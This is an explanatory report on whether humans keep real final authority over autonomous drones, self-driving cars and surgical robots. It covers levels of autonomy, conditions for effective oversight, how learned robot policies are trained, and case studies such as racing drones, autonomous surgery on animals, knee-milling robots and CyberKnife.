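# Human final authority over autonomous drones, self-driving cars and surgical robots

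## What it means for a human to keep the final decision

Drones, self-driving cars and surgical robots can all do parts of their work without step-by-step human instructions. A drone can hold its course and, in some designs, pick its own target. A car can steer and brake through traffic, and a surgical robot can sew a row of stitches. Legislators, armed forces and manufacturers tend to respond to worries about this by assuring people that a human keeps the final decision. In this report, final authority means the power to decide whether a robot's action goes ahead, including the power to stop it early enough to change the outcome.

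In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, the European Parliament endorsed the "supervised autonomy" of surgical robots. A surgeon plans the treatment, and "the final decision regarding its execution will always remain with a human surgeon". Parliament also called for human control over intelligent machines "at all times", yet it defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make and implement decisions independently of external control. These positions are compatible only if someone specifies which decisions a robot may make and which the surgeon keeps, and Parliament did not do so. Read literally, the sentence about surgeons would allow a system in which the surgeon approves an operation at the start but cannot stop it afterwards.

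Diplomats make a similar promise about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, quote Denmark as saying that all use of force "must remain under meaningful human control". Government experts at the United Nations in Geneva have been discussing a draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), that uses the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. In November 2026 the states concerned gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

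SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering vocabulary for automated cars, describes systems at the lower levels of automation that disengage "immediately" when the driver asks. At the two highest levels, the system "may delay" the handover. SAE gives sensible reasons for a delay, such as when a car is halfway through a tight curve or driving in a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. During the delay, software determines when the person's decision takes effect. The document describes what a system's designer intends and imposes no requirements, so a system that works differently doesn't violate it.

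### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. One example is a remotely operated drone whose operator makes the decisions about targeting and the use of force, as described in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Another is a car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. In surgery, *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that generates task strategies and relies on a human to choose among them.

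With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A delivery drone may fly its route alone until an alarm alerts its overseer to deal with bad weather or a broken camera. Similarly, the driver of a car that controls its own steering and speed watches the road for whatever the system misses. In Yang and colleagues' surgical example, the surgeon indicates where the stitches should run, a robot sews them, and the surgeon monitors and steps in as needed.

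The human is *out of the loop* when no person can intervene during the action. Examples are an armed drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link and a car that drives itself along a motorway while its only occupant sleeps. In surgery, the only example is hypothetical, a robot that performs an entire operation without a doctor, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction in 2017.

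These phrases describe a person's relation to a particular action, so more than one can apply to the same machine. The robot that waits for a surgeon to approve its strategy may then perform the task without close oversight. Its surgeon is in the loop for the plan and, at best, on the loop for each cut. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the surgeon's approval of the plan and omit the weaker oversight of the cuts. With weapons, outsiders may be unable to tell which phrase applies, because public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an individual attack, as Anews notes.

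### Why the levels of autonomy do not line up

Cars and surgical robots each have a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The scale for cars relies on two terms. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which a system is designed to work. A *minimal risk condition* is the stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue.

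| Level | Driving, after SAE International | Surgery, after Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving; the car may warn or brake briefly in an emergency | The robot follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | The system controls steering or speed, but not both | The robot guides or assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The system controls both; the driver watches the road and supervises | The robot performs a specific task that the surgeon starts and monitors |
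| 3 | The system does all the driving within its domain; a person must be ready to take over | The robot generates strategies; a human selects or approves one |
| 4 | As Level 3, but the system reaches a minimal risk condition without help | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5 | As Level 4, without limits of domain | The robot performs entire operations without a human |

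The same level of autonomy gives humans different roles in self-driving cars and surgical robots. At Level 4, a car's occupant is a passenger who doesn't need to supervise, while a surgical robot still works under an attending doctor, much as a trainee surgeon does. At Level 3, the person in the car waits for a request to take over, while the surgeon contributes mainly by approving the strategy beforehand.

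The driving levels also do not measure skill, and SAE warns against treating Level 4 as "better" than Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet SAE considers them technically less demanding than a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE holds that no test could conclusively verify the level.

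A single scale of "human-level autonomy" would need a human task common to all three fields, and there isn't one. SAE's top level refers to the roads that a typically skilled driver can manage. Yang and colleagues' top level could mean every procedure that a general surgeon performs, and they add that the range of medical tasks, environments and risks is practically limitless, unlike the range for cars. Weapons have no benchmark of skill. The usual definition, like the US categories, is based on whether the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention in those functions. A crude device that fires at anything matching a sensor pattern could therefore count as fully autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

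The driving levels record the role that the designer expects a person to play. SAE International explains that a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver, and the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car remains the designated fallback even when asleep. That is reasonable for a classification, but it means that a car's level doesn't show whether the person in it is able to exercise authority.

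### What real authority needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address that gap in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", which only seems to offer influence. A working button that halts a whole production line is a real option, however unattractive.
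- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what risk is imminent, which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. A worker who slams a stop button by reflex still has it.
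- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and no grudge, conflict of interest or indifference gets in the way.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so someone who lacks one of them cannot fairly be blamed. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This is a weakness for anyone who wants a fixed threshold, but it suits a comparison of machines as different as a van and a suturing robot. The conditions also interact. A few seconds' warning may be too short for the overseer to understand the situation, and if the overseer has only a split second to override the machine, they lose causal power as well.

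A human can formally be in the loop and still have almost nothing to decide, as happened to one group in an experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), *Don't blame me*. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or only one of the actions selectable. People with a single option chose faster and crashed less often, as expected, since the system had already removed the wrong actions. They also felt less responsible for a crash in the last round, where every action failed. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so could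 not save the drone. They were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, and the questionnaire measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were.

The four conditions concern the overseer, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the machine, its operators and its designers together. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose software reports whether children are present at a target. One correct report is not enough, because the software would have to report children if they were there and none if they were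 not. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies failed a test of this kind. It had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background, so it gave correct answers when only the wolves were in snow but labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has control in this case, because no single person meets both conditions.

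Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a human in the loop. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree in principle, though they doubt that commanders could meet the tracing condition under present arrangements. They argue that control can work at a distance in time, through designers, traffic law or even separate lanes that keep automated cars away from cyclists. Their account therefore allows meaningful control without final authority, since a well-designed machine might track human reasons faithfully even if nobody could stop it. It also allows control for bad ends, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

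### A stop button without a view

A supervisor in a control room might be responsible for a driverless delivery van across the city. Her screen shows the van's speed, battery charge and a light that turns from green to amber when the software detects trouble. She can stop the van by pressing a red button, but she has no camera feed. The company can truthfully tell the city that a human can stop the van at any time.

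Suppose a self-driving van's software mistakes a child stepping off the kerb for a shadow, and the status light on the supervisor's screen stays green. She lacks epistemic access in the most direct way, because her screen looks the same as it has for the past hour. An amber light would help less than it seems to, because she would learn that something was wrong but not what. Stopping is not always safe, since the van may be on a tram line, or a surgical robot may be halfway through a stitch.

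Her button works, but it gives her little causal power if the warning comes too late. At 50 kilometres an hour the van covers about 14 metres every second, so if the warning arrives one second before impact, the button can only stop the van after the collision. She has even less power if the software treats her command as a request and first looks for a suitable place to pull over.

The missing view also weakens the other two conditions, but more slowly. After months of green lights, her attention drifts, and she cannot simply will it back. Suppose the company also counts unnecessary stops and wants a written report on each. Because she saw nothing, she can never show that a stop was necessary. Every stop therefore counts against her, while waiting usually does not, so even a conscientious person could learn to wait.

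Tracking fails too, because the van and its supervisor would have behaved the same way whether or not the child was there. Tracing fails if the engineers knew that the software confused children with shadows but relied on the supervisor to catch the error, and she accepted the responsibility without knowing about the fault. After the collision, investigators would find a named human who had a working stop button and did not press it. Faas and colleagues call a person in her position a scapegoat.

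## How robots are built to act beyond explicit instructions

Even with a perfect camera view, the van's supervisor could not have known what its software would do next, because that depends on how engineers build the machine. The robotics researcher Ji Woong Kim explains in TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* that earlier surgical robots mostly followed a script, much like the arms that weld cars in factories. A script works when every car body arrives in the same position, but traffic, weather and human tissue vary too much for anyone to script a response to each case. Engineers therefore build a general procedure that turns sensor readings into movement, and they train parts of it on data.

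### From sensor to motor

The procedure is a loop that usually runs many times a second. Sensors measure the world, and software combines the measurements into a *state estimate*, a best guess at where the machine is, how it is moving and what surrounds it. The software then predicts how that state will change and chooses a plan, such as a path around a parked lorry. Finally, it converts the plan into motor commands that set a steering angle, a propeller speed or the movement of a joint.

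*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind in a racing drone. A team at Delft University of Technology developed the software, and competition organizers supplied the drone, which weighs just under a kilogram. It flies through a course of square gates without a human pilot or an external positioning system. It carries one camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation.

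| Step | What happens in MonoRace | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera takes 90 images a second; the IMU measures acceleration 1,000 times and rotation 2,000 times a second | Neither (hardware) |
| State estimate | A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate; geometry then locates the gate's corners and, from them, the drone | Learned, then written |
| Prediction | A Kalman filter, a formula that weighs forecasts against new measurements, carries the estimate forward between images | Written |
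| Plan | No separate stage; the network that commands the motors also chooses the line of flight | Learned |
| Motor command | A small neural network sets the motors 500 times a second | Learned |

MonoRace still relies on parts that engineers wrote by hand. In hard turns the accelerometer hit its limit of 16 g and gave badly wrong readings, so the drone lost track of its position and crashed. The team added a rule that replaces the readings with those of a physical model of the drone whenever the two disagree too much. One of the racing networks completed two out of four flights without the rule and three out of three with it. Those are small numbers, but the cause of the crashes was clear from the flight logs, and the engineers could fix it by changing the rules they had written themselves.

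Other teams kept planning separate. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone with distinct modules for perception, estimation, planning and control. That drone reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial that MonoRace won, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the same course. The teams differed in much besides planning, so the difference in speed does not show how much learning helped.

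*SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further than MonoRace by training one system to turn gate images into motor commands without a hand-built state estimate in between, a design engineers call *end-to-end*. According to the paper, no end-to-end racing drone yet combines champion-level flight with onboard computing and full transfer from simulation to reality.

### What a learned policy is

A *learned policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that training data has shaped to turn sensor readings into actions:

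a = π(o)

Here o is the observation, a is the action and π (pi) is the policy. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that removes a rabbit's appendix. The robot's observation is an image from the endoscope plus the roll, tilt and depth of each instrument. Its action is the next 1.6 seconds of movement for both arms, the opening of their jaws, and whether to switch on the current that cuts tissue. A program of written rules is also a function from observations to actions, but a person can read its rules. The robot's policy depends on an image network with 85.7 million adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "avoid the bowel".

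There are two main ways to train a policy. In *imitation learning*, an expert demonstrates the task and the training process makes the policy's actions resemble the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the usual objective in a form equivalent to this:

choose π to minimize E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with s drawn from d(π∗)

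The state s is the situation the robot is in. The expert's policy is π∗, and d(π∗) is the distribution of states the expert encounters. The loss ℓ(s, π) measures how far the action of policy π in state s departs from the expert's, for example 0 for the same action and 1 for a different one. E denotes the average.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The policy practises, usually in simulation, and a reward scores the results. In its standard form the objective is:

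choose π to maximize E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … ]

The reward r(s, a) is a number given for taking action a in state s, the subscripts count the steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. People still express their wishes, but through the reward. The MonoRace team penalized the drone for crashing and for not looking at the gates, because its position estimate depends on seeing them. To prepare the network for a real drone that never exactly matches the simulated one, they randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, in most cases by 40 percent or more.

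Imitation learning has an advantage in surgery because experts already perform the task. But its policies remain brittle in situations unlike the training data, according to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. They can also learn the wrong pattern from the demonstrations. Yee and colleagues deliberately withheld the current jaw opening from their policy because, with that input, it learned to keep closing a jaw that was already closing, which fit the demonstrations well but ignored the tissue.

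### Why small errors compound

The imitation objective counts errors in the states that the expert visited, but a robot at work acts in the states that its own earlier actions have produced. If it drifts somewhere the expert never went, its low error rate in training no longer applies. Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the resulting damage in 2010, and Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon restates it:

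J(π) ≤ J(π∗) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of a task when the learned policy performs it, and J(π∗) is the expected total cost when the expert does. The task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε (epsilon) is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a state the expert typically encounters.

The square arises because a longer task gives the robot both more chances to make a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can affect. In a task of T steps, the robot could make its first mistake at any step, with a probability of about ε each time. It may then be in an unfamiliar situation and, in the worst case, incur the maximum penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying T by ε by T gives T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this problem as an inability to get back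 on track.

Suppose a policy errs once in a thousand steps and the task takes 100 steps. The excess cost is then at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. For a robot that never recovers from its first mistake, the excess is about 4.9, because roughly 9.5 percent of runs contain a mistake and those runs lose about half their steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the upper bound to 40.

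Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do produce quadratic growth, so no better general guarantee exists for this kind of training. In many real tasks, errors grow more slowly. For example, a car that strays a few centimetres from the middle of its lane is still in a situation that its training data probably covers.

Corrective data widens that coverage. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and then lets the policy run. The expert labels the states it reaches, mistakes included, with the action that the expert would have taken there. These examples join the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, the bound becomes:

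J(π) ≤ J(π∗) + uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. ε now measures errors in the states that the learned policy itself visits. If an expert could always repair a mistake at an extra cost of 3, the growing part of the excess in the example would be 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 instead of 10.

This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that the equivalent of u can be arbitrarily large, which returns the bound to its original form, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that DAgger cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case. A surgeon can show a robot how to retry a missed grasp, but not how to reverse a cut to a bile duct. Corrective data therefore helps most with errors that a human supervisor could also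 have repaired, and least with errors where it matters that a human can veto the action beforehand.

### Surgery on pig organs and live rabbits

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, designed a surgical robot to recover from errors. In *SRT-H*, they report that it performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The system has two learned policies. The upper one generates short instructions in ordinary language from images of the operation, and the lower one turns each instruction into instrument movements.

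According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the upper policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between them. To teach recovery, people deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as after a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to get out of them. The training set held about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of matching size, divides the same phase of surgery into 17 tasks and is about 20 hours long.

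The length of that sequence explains the emphasis on recovery. If a robot performed each of 17 tasks correctly 99 percent of the time and could not recover from errors, it would finish the whole sequence only about 84 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it completed the steps on all eight. They describe the runs as free of human intervention, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary, mentions "only routine help from humans". The robot was slower than a human surgeon but its results were comparable to those of a veteran, according to Electronics360, a trade publication. "Human-level" here means finishing a defined part of an operation to a similar standard, but more slowly. Eight successes also leave considerable doubt about reliability, because a robot that failed on 30 percent of gallbladders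 would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of eight successes in a row. The test left out the rest of the operation and used organs on a bench, which do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing, although the team used red dye to imitate blood in one demonstration.

Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on live animals. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations, a little over two hours' worth, on four live rabbits. They then ran the policy on four other rabbits with the cutting current on. It completed the appendectomy in three, controlling the robot for between 15 and 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a programmed safety check on the robot's joints stopped the arm at the handover, before the policy could act, and the surgical team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

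The surgeon in these operations placed the instruments, could take back control at any time and used keypresses to signal the current phase of the operation to the policy. The keypresses compensated for the failure of software that the team had trained to recognize the phase from the video. That software matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6 percent of the steps, because the endoscope's images differed from those in training. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and operations on four rabbits in one day, with no surgeon operating for comparison, cannot establish human-level skill.

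A robot that operates on a live animal is not necessarily autonomous. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (July 2026) reports that human operators remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed a gallbladder from a live pig. Autonomous surgery was still experimental in December 2026, according to Gerosideris's Greek news article *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* (2026).

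### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison with people because both fly the same course against a clock. In 2022, a drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots, and its developers published the result in 2023. Its policy, trained by reinforcement learning, issued commands for total thrust and rates of rotation, as a human pilot does. Swift won several heats and set the fastest time on an indoor track, at speeds of up to about 22 metres per second. It had a stereo camera, and its developers used an external motion-tracking system to train part of the software that estimated its position.

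The Abu Dhabi competition of April 2025 removed those aids. Each autonomous drone had a single camera and no external tracking. Competitors flew two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. MonoRace beat three human world champions in knockout rounds and recorded 16.59 seconds in its semi-final. Two human pilots who raced each other in another heat took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. The official results give no finishing times for the final, which MonoRace won.

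The drone outperforms human pilots in speed over a known course. It carried a map of the gates, and its vision depended on their rectangular shape, whereas a human pilot adapts to a new shape without retraining. It was also less reliable than its victories suggest. The network that won the time trial completed five of seven flights. The team's most cautious network completed 38 of 43, but took about 23 seconds to fly the course.

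MonoRace also could not detect other drones. This did not matter against a single human opponent, but in a race among four autonomous drones it caught up with a slower one and flew into it. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from another racing project, still lists races that mix several humans and robots as an unsolved problem in the field. Bahnam and colleagues expect such fast flight to have mainly civilian uses, but acknowledge possible military ones.

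### Driving models

Both kinds of training can teach a system to drive. Ross and colleagues used imitation on a small scale to teach a policy to steer a car in the video game Super Tux Kart, training it on image features and a human player's actions. Their method, DAgger, performed better in the game than earlier methods. An end-to-end driving model applies the same idea to the whole process, from camera images to a path or steering command.

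A car controlled by a single network from pixels to steering is harder to supervise than one with separate modules. The modular car can display the pedestrian it has detected and its planned path, so a person can compare both with the street. The single network has no such intermediate stage unless its designers add one.

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes the software that a team from the Technical University of Munich used to win the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League with a full-sized car. The paper presents the software as emulating human driving at the limits of a car's grip, with other vehicles close by. The win is good evidence of car control, but it cannot show that a car would drive as safely as a person on a public road, because a race only ranks entrants against one another and a circuit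 has no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Showing this level of safety would require crash rates over very long distances, such as those robotaxi operators accumulate.

### Models that take instructions in words

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Researchers hope that one broadly trained model will handle many tasks with only a little extra training for each. SRT-H also passes instructions in words from one policy to another, but its developers trained it for a single phase of one operation.

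General-purpose models have not yet replaced specialized training in surgery. Yee and colleagues further trained GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for medical robots, on their own demonstrations and tested it in a simulator. It lifted the appendix in 8 of 16 attempts but never completed the approach to the cut, which the best specialized policy completed in 81 percent of attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the specialized policy, which was given the correct phase of the operation while GR00T-H was not. General methods may be better suited to assisting surgeons. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several policies on a narrower task, following the surgeon's suture during stitching, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible.

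Instructions in words also give the supervisor a new way to control the robot. SRT-H is meant to let surgeons correct a robot by speaking to it, which is quicker and more natural than reprogramming. However, unlike a switch that cuts power to the arm, a spoken correction depends on a learned policy to interpret it. "Move left" works to the extent that training linked those words to the right movement in that situation.

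### Predicting a policy from its record

Engineers cannot look up in the code what a learned policy will do in a new case, and neither can the surgeon, driver or operator who has promised to keep the final decision. They have to predict its behaviour from its past performance, so their epistemic access, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, depends on how closely old tests resemble the present situation.

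A supervisor who picks the version of a surgical robot's policy that best imitates a surgeon may pick the most dangerous one. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy by how closely each matched a surgeon's actions in recordings it had not trained on. As they allowed more of the image network to adapt, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent.

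Simulated trials were better, though incomplete. MonoRace's simulator predicted real lap times closely but crashes less well, because it did not reproduce the errors in the drone's vision. Earlier flights were also only indirect evidence about a retrained network. The network that won the time trial also beat a human pilot in the quarter-final, but a retrained version flew the semi-final and the final.

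*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI systems that act in the world, cautions that one completed run may prove a task feasible but reveal little about rare disasters. Even a supervisor who has watched a hundred good runs cannot rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

Engineers can restore some predictability by adding written limits to a learned policy. In the rabbit operations, the cutting current could flow only if the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted it. A surgeon can read those conditions and know in advance that the robot will not cut with an open jaw. Such limits cover only the hazards someone thought to write down, and none of these conditions checks what tissue the jaw has closed on.

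## What the human approves: a plan, a class of targets or a single act

In the rabbit operations, the surgeon chose the phase of the operation and the robot chose where each instrument moved. Both choices led to the same cut, at different levels of detail. A person can approve a single act (cut here, now), a plan (remove this much bone, in this shape), a class of targets (any radar transmitting in this area) or only a goal (drive to the airport). The less detail the person settles, the more the machine decides, and autonomy in this sense moves the person's final decision from the act to the plan.

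Deciding earlier can lead to a better decision, because a surgeon has time to compare options at a planning screen but not while holding a saw. During planning, however, the surgeon cannot know what will have changed by the time the robot starts cutting. Whether approving a plan preserves final authority therefore depends on what the person can still change afterwards and on which effects nobody can undo.

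### Cutting bone to a plan

TSolution One is a robot that shapes the bones of the knee to receive an artificial joint. Its predecessor, Robodoc, entered orthopaedic surgery in 1992. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes its use. The surgeon loads a CT scan of the leg into planning software, picks the implants and fits them to a three-dimensional model of the bones. This takes 15 to 20 minutes, and the surgeon can change anything, losing only time.

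In the operating room, the team opens the knee and pins the thighbone and shinbone to a frame attached to the robot. Most knee robots need the leg held rigidly because movement could shift the cut off the planned plane, as *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy* explains. The surgeon then marks landmarks on both bones, and software matches them to the scan. This step, called registration, locates the plan in the real knee, so a mistake here would put a correct plan in the wrong place.

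The surgeon starts the robot and keeps hold of an override button while it mills all the cuts in both bones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, describes the cutting tool in its *Indications for Use* for this robot as working "under the direction of the surgeon". During the milling, the surgeon can do little more than let the robot continue or stop it. The version that Liow and colleagues used could not tell bone from soft tissue, so the surgeon had to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or halt the machine. It also had no way to change the plan during the operation, which they wanted future versions to offer.

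Stopping has its own risks, since the surgeon can't put back the bone that the cutter has removed and has to finish by hand. This makes the override button a real but unattractive option, in Sterz and colleagues' terms. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robotic procedure in 10 percent of their patients and cite a report of up to 22 percent elsewhere. One common problem was the robot registering the knee as outside its working range. After one abandoned procedure, the shinbone implant ended up too far to the side, and the patient needed another operation 20 months later.

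Newer robots let the surgeon revise the plan much closer to the cut. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60 knee replacements with one such robot, CUVIS-Joint, which lets the surgeon assess the soft tissue and change the plan while the knee is open. The arm then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon protects the surrounding tissue. In 57 of the 60 knees the leg ended up within 3 degrees of straight, though the study had no comparison group.

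### Aiming at a tumour that moves

CyberKnife, a radiosurgery system that carries a radiation source on a robot arm, can treat lung tumours. Clinicians approve a target, a dose and a set of beams, but they cannot fix in advance exactly where each beam should point, because the tumour moves with every breath.

The machine works this out during treatment. Samadi Miandoab, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A glimpse into the CyberKnife robotic radiosurgery system*, describe the steps:

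1. Cameras follow three lights on the patient's body 26 times a second, while X-rays show where the tumour is, usually by way of small markers implanted in or near it.
2. Software builds a model that links the movement of the lights to the position of the tumour. *Real-time intrafraction motion monitoring in external beam radiotherapy* puts the minimum at eight pairs of X-rays from different points in the breathing cycle.
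3. During treatment the model estimates the tumour's position from the lights alone. A second model predicts 115 to 200 milliseconds ahead, depending on the version, to make up for the delay between measuring and moving.
4. New X-rays every 30 to 60 seconds correct the first model.

Nobody could approve these movements one at a time. *Patient-specific factors associated with tumour motion in lung stereotactic body radiation therapy* (Gill, Bucknell and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 109 patients and found an average of about 2,700 robot positions with the beam on per treatment plan. Tumours moved an average of about 6 millimetres along the length of the body, and the most mobile one moved 23 millimetres.

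The model also goes out of date quickly. *Evaluation of tracking accuracy of the CyberKnife system using a webcam* cites an estimate that, without fresh X-rays, the system would raise an alarm after 1.1 minutes on average. Coughs, deep breaths and shifts in position can disrupt the model, and Gill and colleagues report that the system then usually has to build a new one. According to *Comparing dosimetric performance of robust and planning target volume‐based optimization*, the beam stops if an X-ray shows the tumour too far from its predicted position. People set this limit beforehand. *Technical note* describes a version of the tracking software for another radiotherapy machine in which users set the threshold for an automatic pause.

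In radiation treatment, clinicians approve a plan together with the conditions under which the machine must stop following it. They can halt the treatment, but they cannot undo radiation already delivered. A pause is probably less disruptive than in bone surgery, because the remaining beams can wait while the system builds a new model, whereas a surgeon must finish a half-milled knee the same day.

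### How many surgical robots work from a plan

Most surgical robots on the US market still leave each act to the surgeon. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched almost 38,000 FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and identified 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon keeps continuous control, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. None reached Level 4 or 5. Their scale has no Level 0, so a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands also counts as Level 1.

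| Robot | Level | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| TSolution One | 3 | Mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and lines up the tool that harvests them |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements during knee surgery |
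| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help to steer instruments in heart procedures |
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and identifies anatomy on the screen |

The levels do not rank these robots by how much harm a wrong action could do. Senhance and AquaBeam share a level, but a surgeon can move back a camera that Senhance has placed badly and cannot restore prostate tissue that AquaBeam has wrongly removed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. They also point out that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", because every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

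Experts also disagree about which level a robot belongs to. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3 because its software designs a procedure for the individual patient, although Liow and colleagues describe the surgeon as doing the planning. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place bone-milling robots at Level 4 because the machine removes the tissue by itself. They also put laser eye surgery at Level 4, and consider pacemakers Level 5 "in all but name" because these act on the patient for years with no clinician involved. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns Level 2 to dental robots that drill the jaw by themselves according to an approved plan. Because much the same division of labour has received three different ratings, the level is a poor guide to what the surgeon has approved. It is more informative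 to ask who wrote the plan, who carries it out and whether anyone can revise it in between.

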